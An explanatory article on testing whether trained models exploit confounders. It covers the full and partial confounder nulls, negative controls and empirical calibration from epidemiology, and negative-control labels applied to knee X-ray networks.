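# Negative controls and permutation tests for detecting confounder exploitation in trained models

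## What it means for a model to exploit a confounder

In machine learning, a confounder is a variable associated with both a model's input and the label, but which the developers do not want the model to use. Common examples are the hospital that took a scan, the age of the patient and the format of an exam question. A model trained to find pneumonia on X-rays may score well because it recognises scans from the hospital that treats most of the pneumonia cases. Its accuracy does not distinguish it from a model that detects the disease, and the difference may appear only when someone uses the model at another hospital.

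The two main families of tests for confounder exploitation are negative controls and permutation tests. In a negative control, a method from epidemiology, the analyst repeats the evaluation where the legitimate signal cannot be present and takes any remaining success as a sign of bias. In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the labels many times and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. Both need a precise hypothesis, but "the model uses the confounder" can mean at least four different things.

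### The variables and the causal graph

Let X be the input, Y the true label, C the confounder and Ŷ the model's prediction (a yes or no, or a numerical score). Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, draws the causal relations between X, Y and C for a phone app that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement recordings. The disease changes how people walk, so an arrow runs from Y to X. Age also changes how people walk (C to X) and raises the risk of the disease (C to Y). Enrolment in the study links age and disease too, because younger people and people with the disease sign up more readily. Among those who signed up, the two would therefore be associated even if age carried no risk. An arrow also runs from X to Ŷ, because the model computes its prediction from the input alone.

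Information about C can therefore reach the prediction by two routes. The direct route runs through the input (C to X to Ŷ), as when the model picks up the slower gait of older people. The indirect route runs through the disease, as when older people are ill more often and the model detects signs of illness in the recording. Only the direct route is a fault, because any model that detects a disease will give higher scores to a group in which the disease is more common. Much of the difficulty in testing for confounding is telling the two routes apart.

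### Two hospitals and three models

Suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each. A has 800 ill patients and B has 200, perhaps because A takes the referrals. Three models each score every patient from a scan.

The usual measure of such scores is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores because it is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank statistic, a result that *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits to Hanley and McNeil (1982).

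Model 1 uses only the hospital, scoring every patient at A as 1 and every patient at B as 0. In 64% of pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill one is at A and the healthy one at B, so Model 1 orders them correctly. In another 32%, both patients are at the same hospital and their scores tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Model 2 responds only to the disease. At both hospitals, ill patients score 0.74 higher on average than healthy ones, and scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model's AUC is 0.70.

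Model 3 uses both by adding 1.5 to Model 2's score for every patient at A. Its AUC over all 2,000 patients is about 0.84. Within either hospital, the added amount is the same for every patient, so the ranking doesn't change and the within-site AUC stays at 0.70.

| | Reads | Pooled AUC | Within-site AUC | Pooled AUC if half the patients at each hospital were ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | hospital | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
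| Model 2 | disease | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model 3 | both | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The model that cannot detect the disease beats the model that can on the pooled figure, which is the one a developer would normally report. Chaibub Neto describes the same problem with sex as the confounder instead of hospital. If most of the cases in a study are men and most of the controls are women, a classifier that detects only sex can score very well on held-out data from that study and fail in the general population.

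### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A confounder C is available if it predicts the label in the data. It is encoded if the model's internal state or output contains information about C. The model relies on it if changing C, with all else fixed, changes the prediction. It is inflating if it raises the measured score. None of the first three properties guarantees the next.

In the example, the hospital is available because it predicts illness regardless of what the model does. If a technician removed every trace of the hospital from the scans, it would still be available in the records, but a model could encode it only through the disease.

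That exception matters for encoding. Model 2 has no access to the hospital, yet its scores run higher at A, where more patients are ill. Using those scores to guess which of two patients came from A would give an AUC of 0.62. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) makes the general point that when the label and confounder are truly associated, a model with no access to the confounder can still produce outputs that correlate with it.

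The internal state of a network is even weaker evidence of reliance. Researchers usually inspect it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) probed for patients' self-reported race in a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, and got AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. They got 0.77 to 0.79 from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 from one with random weights. So a successful probe mostly shows that the information is in the image and remains in the network's activations. Glocker and colleagues conclude that such a result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

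*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how easily patient characteristics can be read from a network's representation with how much a disease classifier needs them. The study used 230,697 X-rays and six pretrained networks. For each characteristic, the researchers subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic, refitted the disease classifier, and recorded how far its AUC fell. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read out, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read out (0.774), but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC the most, by 0.018. These drops measure only linear use, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the representation after the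 subtraction, with an AUC of 0.97. Because the researchers refitted the classifier after each removal, a drop near zero shows that a classifier can do without the characteristic, but not that the original classifier didn't use it.

To say that a model relies on C is to claim that changing C would change its output. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output would be the same whatever value C had taken, with everything else fixed. In the example, this means that a patient at A would get the same score if they had gone to B instead. Models 1 and 3 fail this test, and Model 2 passes.

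But a model can rely on a confounder without improving its score. If half the patients at each hospital were ill, Model 3 would still add 1.5 points at A. Those points would then be unrelated to illness, and the AUC would fall to 0.66, below Model 2's. Whether C inflates a score therefore depends on the test data as well as the model.

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, report a real case with some support for all four claims. They trained a standard network to tell 122 people with HIV from 223 healthy controls by brain scans. The patients were older, at 51 years on average against 45, so age was available. A probe predicted the controls' ages from the network's features with a correlation of 0.95, so age was encoded. The network missed nearly two thirds of the younger patients, as one would expect if a young-looking brain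 made it more likely to predict "healthy". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients and on controls, fell from 71.6% to 68.4% on a subset in which both groups had the same ages.

A three-point drop on a smaller sample would not be convincing by itself, since the subset might have been harder. But a second network, which Zhao and colleagues had trained to discard age, scored 74.1% on everybody and 74.2% on the same subset, so inflation by age is the more likely explanation.

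### The full and partial confounder nulls

Statistical tests address the four claims only indirectly, by testing a null hypothesis, a specific statement about the data that the analyst tries to reject. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses the dependence on those other assumptions. A small p-value does not identify which assumption failed, and a large one does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

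A test's false-positive rate is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and analysts usually aim for 5%. Its power is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is false. A test with low power will usually miss a confounder that the model exploits, so a nonsignificant result from such a test is poor evidence that the model isn't exploiting one.

An analyst who wants to claim that an association is absent needs a stricter procedure. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) asked whether patients whose demographics an X-ray model encodes strongly are also the ones an attacker can most easily identify as part of the training data. They counted the association as zero only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the correlation lay between −0.1 and 0.1, among other criteria. All 72 associations in their main dataset met that standard.

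The null hypotheses for confounding both concern conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases that share the same value of the third, knowing one tells nothing about the other. Shoe size and reading ability are associated among schoolchildren, but much less so among children of the same age. Spisak applies the idea to the triplet of label, prediction and confounder:

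- The full confounder null is Ŷ ⟂ Y | C. Among cases with the same value of the confounder, the prediction carries no information about the label, so the confounder explains all of the performance.
- The partial confounder null is Ŷ ⟂ C | Y. Among cases with the same label, the prediction carries no information about the confounder.

Model 1 satisfies the full null, because it gives all patients at the same hospital the same score. It violates the partial null, because ill patients at A score higher than ill patients at B. Model 2 violates the full null, because ill patients score higher than healthy patients within each hospital, but it satisfies the partial null, because ill patients have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals. Model 3 satisfies neither null. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) derives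 the same three patterns from causal graphs, assuming that no two routes in the graph cancel exactly.

Rejection is desirable for the full null but undesirable for the partial null, so the outcomes are easy to misread. Rejecting the full null means that the model has learned something besides C, which could be the disease or a second, unrecorded confounder. Rejecting the partial null means that the prediction depends on C in a way that the label does not account for. Model 3 would lead to both rejections, which do not contradict each other. Spisak considers the full null less useful in practice. A little real signal can be enough to reject it even when the model gets most of its score from the confounder.

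Neither null is equivalent to the model not relying on C. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the label causes the input, as a disease causes the marks on a scan, a model that does not rely on C must satisfy the partial null. Such a model can violate the partial null when the input causes the label, as in their example of predicting from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. If the confounder and the label in that example are related only through a common cause, the model's predictions are unconditionally independent of C but in general do not satisfy the partial null. An analyst therefore has to know whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label before choosing the test.

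The reverse inference, from the partial null to no reliance, is invalid. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences bounds how often a change in C would change a yes-or-no prediction. For example, a model could reverse its answer for any patient who moved to the other hospital, from no to yes for a random half and from yes to no for the rest. Both hospitals would show the same mix of answers, so the partial null would hold even though every prediction depends on the hospital. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in a real model. Partial cancellation, where a cue raises the score for some patients and lowers it for others, is more plausible, and it would make the dependence look weaker than it is.

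### When using the confounder is legitimate

No statistical test can decide whether C ought to count as a confounder. Age, for example, helps doctors diagnose many diseases. Chaibub Neto acknowledges this in a footnote, but says age is irrelevant when the goal is to find out how much disease signal an algorithm has learned. In the HIV study, age and disease are hard to separate even in principle, because the infection itself speeds up the ageing of the brain. A model stripped of everything that correlates with age would therefore lose part of what it should detect.

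Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how machine-learning researchers judge a correlation to be spurious, and found that few use a formal causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it will not hold on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it could do harm. One example is a pneumonia model that learned to detect the metal token technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, whose position differs between hospitals. All four objections apply to the token, but some correlations are open to only some of them. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated only because the moon affects both, yet one could predict the tide from the light fairly well for as long as there is a moon.

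Which model is better for the two hospitals depends on the intended use. If A and B share one waiting list for follow-up scans and their referral pattern is stable, a patient's hospital is valid evidence about the risk of illness, and Model 3, with an AUC of 0.84, is the right choice. A doctor at A who wants to know which of her own patients are ill gains nothing from the hospital bonus, so Models 2 and 3 are equally good for her. If the referrals switched, so that B had the 800 ill patients and A the 200, Model 3's AUC would drop to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while Model 2's would still be 0.70.

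## Negative controls in epidemiology

Testing the full or partial confounder null requires a record of the confounder, but negative controls can reveal bias from a confounder that nobody measured. Epidemiologists need them because they mostly study people who chose their own treatments and habits, and who therefore differ in ways that medical records don't capture.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology. Lipsitch and colleagues took the idea from the laboratory, where experimenters often repeat a test without its key ingredient, or measure an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. Any effect that still appears must have another cause. An epidemiologist can similarly repeat the whole analysis with one variable replaced so that no effect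 is possible. Any association that still appears must be due to bias or chance.

A negative control replaces either the outcome or the exposure (the treatment or habit under study) in the original analysis. A negative-control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect but that shares sources of bias with the original outcome. A negative-control exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome but shares sources of bias with the original exposure. For a trained model, the corresponding controls are a label that should not be predictable from the input and an input without the relevant evidence.

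### The two conditions

Under both definitions, the control must have no causal link to the variable the analyst pairs it with. It must also share the bias structure of the variable it replaces, meaning that whatever distorts the main association, such as an unmeasured common cause, must also distort the control association.

If the exposure does affect a negative-control outcome, the analyst mistakes a real effect for bias. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) may be an example. The study compared 399,615 American patients who had a diagnosis of psychological stress with the same number of matched patients who did not. One of its negative-control outcomes was raised haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. But stress hormones raise blood sugar, so stress could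 plausibly affect this outcome. If it does, the researchers would have counted that effect as bias and been too sceptical of any effect of stress on the skin.

Even curated lists of controls can contain such errors. Hauben, Aronson and Ferner (2016) reported evidence that a drug-safety research partnership had misclassified some of the drugs and outcomes it listed as "gold standard" negative controls.

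A negative control that does not share the bias can show no association even when the main estimate is badly wrong. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, give an example of detection bias, which arises when doctors look harder for an outcome in one group than in the other. Their example comes from a study of people with chronic kidney disease and high blood potassium, some of whom stopped taking a drug that raises potassium while others continued. High potassium recurred more often in those who continued, but doctors probably also tested their blood more often. Because high potassium causes no symptoms unless it is extreme, more tests would find more cases even if the true rates were equal.

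That study used bone fractures as the negative-control outcome. A fracture usually sends a patient to hospital whether or not anyone is monitoring their blood, so the two groups would have similar fracture rates however severe the detection bias was. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another laboratory value instead, such as cholesterol, that the drug does not plausibly affect but doctors would probably test in the same patients.

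Researchers can usually settle from medical knowledge whether a causal link is plausible. The assumption of a shared bias structure is harder to defend because it concerns unmeasured factors, and Bots and colleagues call it untestable. They cite a review of 184 papers, of which 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to address and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

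### Influenza vaccination before the influenza season

The best-known use of a negative control concerns influenza vaccination in older people. Observational studies had estimated that vaccination cut their mortality by about half. But the review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* points out that influenza was thought to cause less than 10% of deaths in that age group, so even a perfect vaccine could not have halved mortality.

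One of these studies, *Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in the community-dwelling elderly*, covered 713,872 person-seasons. According to Patient Care Online, vaccinated members had a 48% lower risk of death after adjustment. When the researchers modelled a hypothetical unmeasured confounder, the reduction shrank only to 33%. If influenza caused 10% of deaths, even a perfect vaccine could reduce deaths by only 10%, so the modelled confounder was probably too weak.

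Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, measured the bias instead of assuming its size. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each influenza season. An influenza vaccine can prevent few deaths when almost nobody has influenza, so deaths before the season serve as a negative-control outcome. The table gives relative risks (the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people) with 95% confidence intervals.

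| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalisation for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During influenza season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After influenza season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before influenza was widespread, when the vaccine could have prevented few deaths. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for the whole association between vaccination and lower mortality during influenza season. The bias would also explain why the association weakened over time. People close to death in autumn seldom get vaccinated, and as they die, the remaining unvaccinated people become more like the vaccinated ones.

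This control is unusually convincing because it uses the same people and outcome as the main analysis and changes only the time. Núñez and Matthews recommend the same approach for detection bias. Studies of covid-19 vaccines, for example, have compared infections in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies have formed.

Jackson and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adjusting for the illnesses in people's medical records, but the estimates moved further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba over six influenza seasons. Adjustment made the vaccine look more effective, and the vaccine looked most effective before the season.

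This probably happened because two biases were pulling in opposite directions. Doctors urge people with chronic illnesses to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look worse than it is, while people in good general health are more willing to accept it, which makes it look better. Diagnosis codes record chronic illnesses but contain little information about general frailty, so adjusting for them would remove the first bias, which had been partly hiding the second. The findings in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* fit this explanation. Adjustment at least partly corrected for the targeting of ill people, but nearly half of the studies still found significant "effectiveness" outside the influenza season.

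An analyst can also use a negative control to check whether a better adjustment has worked. In a later study reported by MDedge, a team led by Michael Jackson found that vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the influenza season. The difference almost disappeared after the team controlled for frailty and poor health. This makes the same adjustment more credible during the influenza season, although new confounding could still arise in winter.

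These findings do not show that the vaccine is ineffective. Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, also found an association before the season, but it strengthened when influenza arrived. They estimated the vaccine's effectiveness against hospitalisation for pneumonia and influenza at 8.5% in people aged 65 and over (95% interval 3.3 to 13.5%) and 12.4% in those aged 50 to 64. More recent research has used laboratory tests for influenza, which make the results less sensitive to differences in general health. In a study of 1,106,628 Californians, Zhu (2026), in *Influenza Vaccine and Associated Infection and Death in California, 2024 to 2025*, reported that vaccinated people were 40% less likely to have laboratory-confirmed influenza. Among people aged 65 and over with confirmed influenza, those who had been vaccinated were 29% less likely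 to die of influenza-related causes.

### Empirical calibration

A single negative control can show that a study design is biased. With several dozen, an analyst can estimate how large the bias tends to be and compare the main result with that estimate instead of with zero. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) developed this method, called empirical calibration, for studies of drug side effects.

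Let yᵢ be the logarithm of the estimated odds ratio for negative control i, and sᵢ its standard error. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, so its logarithm is 0. Let bᵢ be the bias, the value that yᵢ would approach if the study were infinitely large. An ordinary significance test assumes that bᵢ is 0. Schuemie and colleagues assume instead that the biases follow a normal distribution:

bᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²) and yᵢ ~ N(bᵢ, sᵢ²)

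They choose the values of μ and σ that make the observed control estimates most probable. The mean μ is the average bias of the study design, and σ is how much the bias varies from one drug to another. For a new drug with estimate y and standard error s, the test statistic is

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

and the calibrated p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable lies at least as far from 0 as z. If μ and σ are both 0, this is the ordinary test.

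Schuemie and colleagues applied the method to their own replications of published studies. In one, they tested whether isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, causes acute liver injury, using a cohort design that compares people who took the drug with similar patients who took other drugs. In another, they tested whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract, using a case–control design that compares the past prescriptions of people with and without the bleeding. For each outcome, they then searched for drugs with no known link to it. They excluded a drug if its official label or a standard reference book mentioned the outcome, or if a published study had found that the drug causes it. This left 37 controls for liver injury and 67 for bleeding, though some had too little data for an estimate.

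If the designs had been unbiased, about 5% of the controls would have been significant at the usual threshold, but 17 of 34 were significant in the cohort study and 33 of 46 in the case–control study. A third design, which compared periods on and off the drug in the same people, also produced 33 false positives out of 46.

For isoniazid, the odds ratio was 4.0, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 6.0. Its logarithm is 1.39, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of 0.20. The ordinary z is therefore 1.39/0.20, or nearly 7. The cohort controls had μ = −0.05 and σ = 0.54, so the calibrated statistic is

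z = (1.39 + 0.05) / √(0.54² + 0.20²) = 1.44 / 0.58 ≈ 2.5

which gives a p-value of 0.01. Isoniazid stands out from drugs that do not harm the liver, but by much less than the ordinary test suggests.

For sertraline, the odds ratio was 2.2 and the ordinary p-value was below 0.001. But the case–control design had an average bias of μ = 0.90, so a typical harmless drug had an odds ratio of about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio was slightly lower than that, and its calibrated p-value was 0.71. Its effect was therefore indistinguishable from the usual bias in this design, but this does not show that sertraline is safe.

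Calibration also limits what a study can detect, however large it is. More patients make s smaller but leave σ unchanged. In the cohort design, with σ = 0.54, even a study of unlimited size would need an odds ratio above about 2.7 to reach significance. Schuemie and colleagues accept that their method probably makes studies miss many more real effects, and regard better study designs as the remedy.

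The choice of controls matters more than they suggest. Removing six drugs with an obvious link to stomach ulcers or anaemia lowered μ from 0.90 to 0.76 and σ from 0.35 to 0.22, which they describe as small changes. But if a very large case–control study found an odds ratio of 4, the calibrated p-value would be about 0.16 with all the controls and about 0.004 without those six.

Lipsitch and colleagues require each control to share the bias of the main association, but calibration requires only that the controls as a group represent the biases that the main estimate might have. More precisely, *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* assumes that the bias of the new estimate is exchangeable with the biases of the controls, meaning that swapping it with the bias of any control would leave the joint distribution of the biases unchanged. A variable with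 no bias therefore makes a poor control. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of a study of diet, where other foods would probably be good controls but the last digit of a person's zip code would not.

Bots and colleagues cite research showing that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls are unrepresentative. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, warns that a non-negligible share of invalid controls biases the fitted distribution and therefore the false-positive rate. Schuemie and colleagues expected a few invalid controls to do little harm, which is reasonable for 67 controls but less so for a short list.

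They also estimated that at least 54% of the significant results in published observational studies would no longer be significant after calibration. This estimate assumes a modest bias distribution (μ = 0, σ = 0.25) for every study in the literature. Since they also say that researchers must repeat the calibration for each database, the 54% is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

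The stress study by Curman and colleagues is a recent example of calibration with fewer controls. It found that patients with a stress diagnosis had a 20% higher rate of hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease (95% interval 13% to 27%). After calibration against 22 negative-control outcomes, the estimate fell only to 17%, because the average bias was small, but the interval widened to 0% to 37%. The p-value rose to 0.049, which is weak evidence from a study that tested eight diseases.

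### Correcting the bias with a pair of controls

The simplest way to correct an estimate is to remove the bias found in the negative control. This is valid only if the bias is the same size in both analyses, which it clearly was not for influenza vaccination. If the bias before the season had persisted unchanged, the vaccine's own relative risk of death would be 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, meaning that vaccination increased deaths by 44%. It is much more likely that the bias had shrunk by winter.

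Using a negative-control exposure and a negative-control outcome together can show how the two biases compare in size. Suppose that, for every 100 people, the vaccinated spend 5 fewer days a month in hospital than the unvaccinated during the influenza season, and 2 fewer days before it. Simple subtraction would attribute 3 of the 5 days to the vaccine.

The example can also include a negative-control exposure, such as a past tetanus booster. Healthier people may be more likely to have had the booster, but it does not prevent winter illness. Suppose that, among people with the same influenza vaccination status, those with the booster spend 2 fewer days in hospital during the season and 1 fewer before it. The booster could not have caused either difference, so both must reflect health, and health must have twice the effect on hospital days during the season as before it. The 2-day gap between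 vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the season therefore corresponds to a 4-day gap during it, which leaves 1 day as the effect of the vaccine.

The rule "multiply by two" is a simple case of a confounding bridge function. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, set out the general method, which they credit to Miao and colleagues. Let T be the treatment, Y the outcome, U the unmeasured confounder, W the negative-control outcome and Z the negative-control exposure. The bridge assumption is that some function h satisfies

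E[Y | T = t, U] = E[h(W) | T = t, U]

for each treatment t. The function h converts the control outcome into a quantity that depends on the confounder in the same way as the real outcome does. Nobody can fit h to this equation directly, because U is unmeasured. The analyst instead finds an h for which Y and h(W) have the same average at every value of Z within each treatment group. Averaging h(W) over the whole population then gives the expected outcome if everyone had received treatment t.

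This works only if Z carries enough information about U, a requirement called completeness. Formally, if a function g(W) averages zero at every value of Z within a treatment group, then g(W) itself must be zero in that group. If the tetanus booster were unrelated to health, both of its differences would be zero and their ratio would be undefined. Because people either had the booster or didn't, it also gives only one ratio, which is not enough if frailty and willingness to see a doctor bias the two periods differently. When all the variables are categorical, each control must have at least as many categories as the unmeasured confounder.

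The method also needs both controls to be valid. Given the confounder, the booster must be unrelated to hospital stays in either period, and the influenza vaccine must not affect hospital stays before the season. Suppose the booster prevented half a day in hospital during the season, perhaps because the appointment led a doctor to treat something else. Health would then account for only 1.5 of the 2 days, so the correct multiplier would be 1.5 and the vaccine's real effect would be 2 days, twice the corrected estimate.

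Penning de Vries and Groenwold studied such failures by calculating the bias in artificial populations. In some cases, the corrected estimate was considerably further from the truth than the uncorrected one. They cite an earlier study by Vlassis and colleagues in which the uncorrected estimate was consistently better. An analyst can combine more controls to capture a more complicated confounder, but each added control must also be valid. Using negative controls to correct bias is therefore much riskier than using them to detect it.

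### Interpreting the result of a control

Penning de Vries and Groenwold argue that a negative control can falsely indicate confounding and can also miss confounding that is present. It can falsely indicate confounding because an association with the control may come from another bias, or from a confounder that does not affect the main outcome. In the stress study, patients with a stress diagnosis made 11.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 8.7 for the others. More visits give doctors more opportunities to record an ingrowing nail, one of the 22 control outcomes. An association with ingrowing nails could therefore arise without confounding, and it would be no reason to distrust an estimate for death, which is recorded however often a patient sees a doctor.

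Opposite biases can also cancel in the control but not in the main analysis. Chronic illness and general good health both influence who gets an influenza vaccine, and they bias the comparison in opposite directions. If these biases happened to cancel for the control outcome, the control result would be null. The main estimate could still be biased, because the same illness can affect the two outcomes to different degrees.

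A negative control may also be too weak to reveal bias. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, the relative risk of hospitalisation after the influenza season was 0.95, with a confidence interval that included 1. An analyst who used only that control would have found no significant bias, although the same outcome in the same cohort showed a clear bias before the season. If the control outcome is rare, the test also has low power.

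For these reasons, Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result and how they will interpret it. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the result can choose one that makes it pass or fail. For example, the relative risk of 0.95 passes if its 95% interval only has to include 1, but fails if the whole interval must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, because the interval extends down to 0.85.

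The margin should also depend on how bias in the control relates to bias in the main estimate, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out. If the main estimate has twice the bias of the control, a 10% margin for the control allows a bias of about 20% in the main estimate. Researchers rarely know this ratio, so a strict margin is safer.

Negative controls should also be chosen before the main results are known. Curman and colleagues planned only two negative-control outcomes, removal of the appendix and age-related hearing loss, and added the other 20 after peer review. They disclose this, but readers cannot rule out that knowledge of the main results influenced the selection.

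Using more controls doesn't necessarily make the conclusion clearer. Bots and colleagues warn that pooling controls that disagree can give an average bias of zero even when individual controls are biased. In the cohort design that Schuemie and colleagues used for isoniazid, for example, the average bias was close to zero, yet half of the controls were significant, some in the harmful direction and some in the protective one. One remedy Bots and colleagues mention is to rank the controls beforehand by how likely they are to meet the assumptions and give more weight to the best ones.

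Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that weaken associations. If medical records miss many cases of stress, some patients classed as unstressed are actually stressed, and the two groups become more alike. The estimated effect of stress on skin disease would then shrink, but a negative control would still show no association, as expected. A positive control, where an effect is known to be present, is more useful here. Curman and colleagues included depression and burns as positive controls because earlier research had linked both to stress. If a study fails to find associations like these, its null results for other diseases are weak evidence that stress has no effect on them.

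## Asking a model to predict what the input cannot show

Negative-control outcomes need little adaptation to test trained models. The analyst keeps the images and the training procedure but replaces the diagnosis with a label that the images should not reveal, such as whether the patient drinks beer. If a network trained on this label beats chance on held-out patients, the images must contain something that predicts the label, and a network trained on the diagnosis might also be able to use it.

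### The procedure

1. Choose a label that has no plausible link to the anatomy in the image but varies with the suspected confounder.
2. Train a network on that label, with the same images, architecture, settings and division of patients into training and test sets as for the diagnosis.
3. Record its AUC on the test patients.
4. Shuffle the label among patients, retrain from scratch and record the AUC again. Repeat this B times.
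5. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the label is independent of the images. If it is true, the patients' labels are exchangeable and the real run is equivalent to one more shuffle. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, so 20 networks must be trained, including the one with the real labels.

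A version that needs less computation trains one network and shuffles only the test labels. This is valid if no patient has images in both the training and test sets. If some do, the network can score well by recognising a patient and recalling the label. Retraining after each shuffle accounts for this, but only if all of a patient's images share one label after the shuffle. The networks trained on shuffled labels then benefit from the overlap too, and the reference AUCs rise above 0.5. Shuffling image by image would break the link between a patient's images, leave the reference at 0.5 and make the overlap look like a real signal.

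Like any negative-control outcome, the label must also share the bias of the diagnosis, and that bias must be strong enough to detect. If 55% of patients at one hospital drink beer and 45% at another of the same size, a network that recognises the hospital perfectly will reach an AUC of only 0.55. The analyst can calculate this figure from the records before training. Training the same architecture to predict the hospital is a useful positive control because it shows whether the network can learn to recognise the hospital.

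### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) ran a widely reported experiment of this kind in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. They analysed more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American arthritis study whose participants also answered questions about their diet (Medical Economics, 2024). They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict from the X-ray alone whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Health Imaging, *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*).

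ZME Science wrongly calls these figures accuracies. The networks also produced saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on the language people use about AI, describes these maps as spurious. A map that highlights part of the knee is therefore poor evidence that the network has found something medically meaningful there.

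The team also trained networks to predict possible confounders. ZME Science reports accuracies of 98.7% for sex, 98.2% for the clinical site and 92.1% for race. The networks could also predict the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the X-ray. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had identified the clinical site with over 95% accuracy in an earlier paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*. They also found that patients' demographics and outcomes varied significantly between sites, so a model could use the site as a shortcut for predicting outcomes.

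When the researchers removed variables such as the manufacturer or the site, the networks still found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as "only marginally successful". According to Hill, a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored.

### Labels that the image can partly reveal

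Beer drinking is an imperfect negative control, however, because a knee X-ray shows a person's sex, and men drink more beer than women. Age and weight are probably linked to beer drinking too, and *RoentMod*, a paper about editing chest X-rays, notes that models can estimate age, sex and body size from medical images. Beer drinking may therefore fail the first condition for a negative control, that the label has no link to the input.

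If a yes-or-no characteristic is the only predictor, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between its frequencies in the two groups. Suppose women made up 70% of the people who avoid beer and 35% of those who drink it. Sex alone would then give an AUC of 0.5 + 0.35/2, or about 0.68.

This offers a second explanation for the failed attempts to remove the cues. If sex supplied most of the signal, deleting traces of the hospital could not have removed it. A network that uses sex to predict beer drinking is still using something other than the knee's health, but the remedy is different, because preprocessing that removes a hospital's marker from the corner of an image cannot remove the differences between male and female bones.

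NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024) says the networks used race, gender, city and scanner model to make the dietary predictions. The accuracies for those characteristics do not establish this, because they come from networks trained to predict them, not from the network trained to predict beer drinking.

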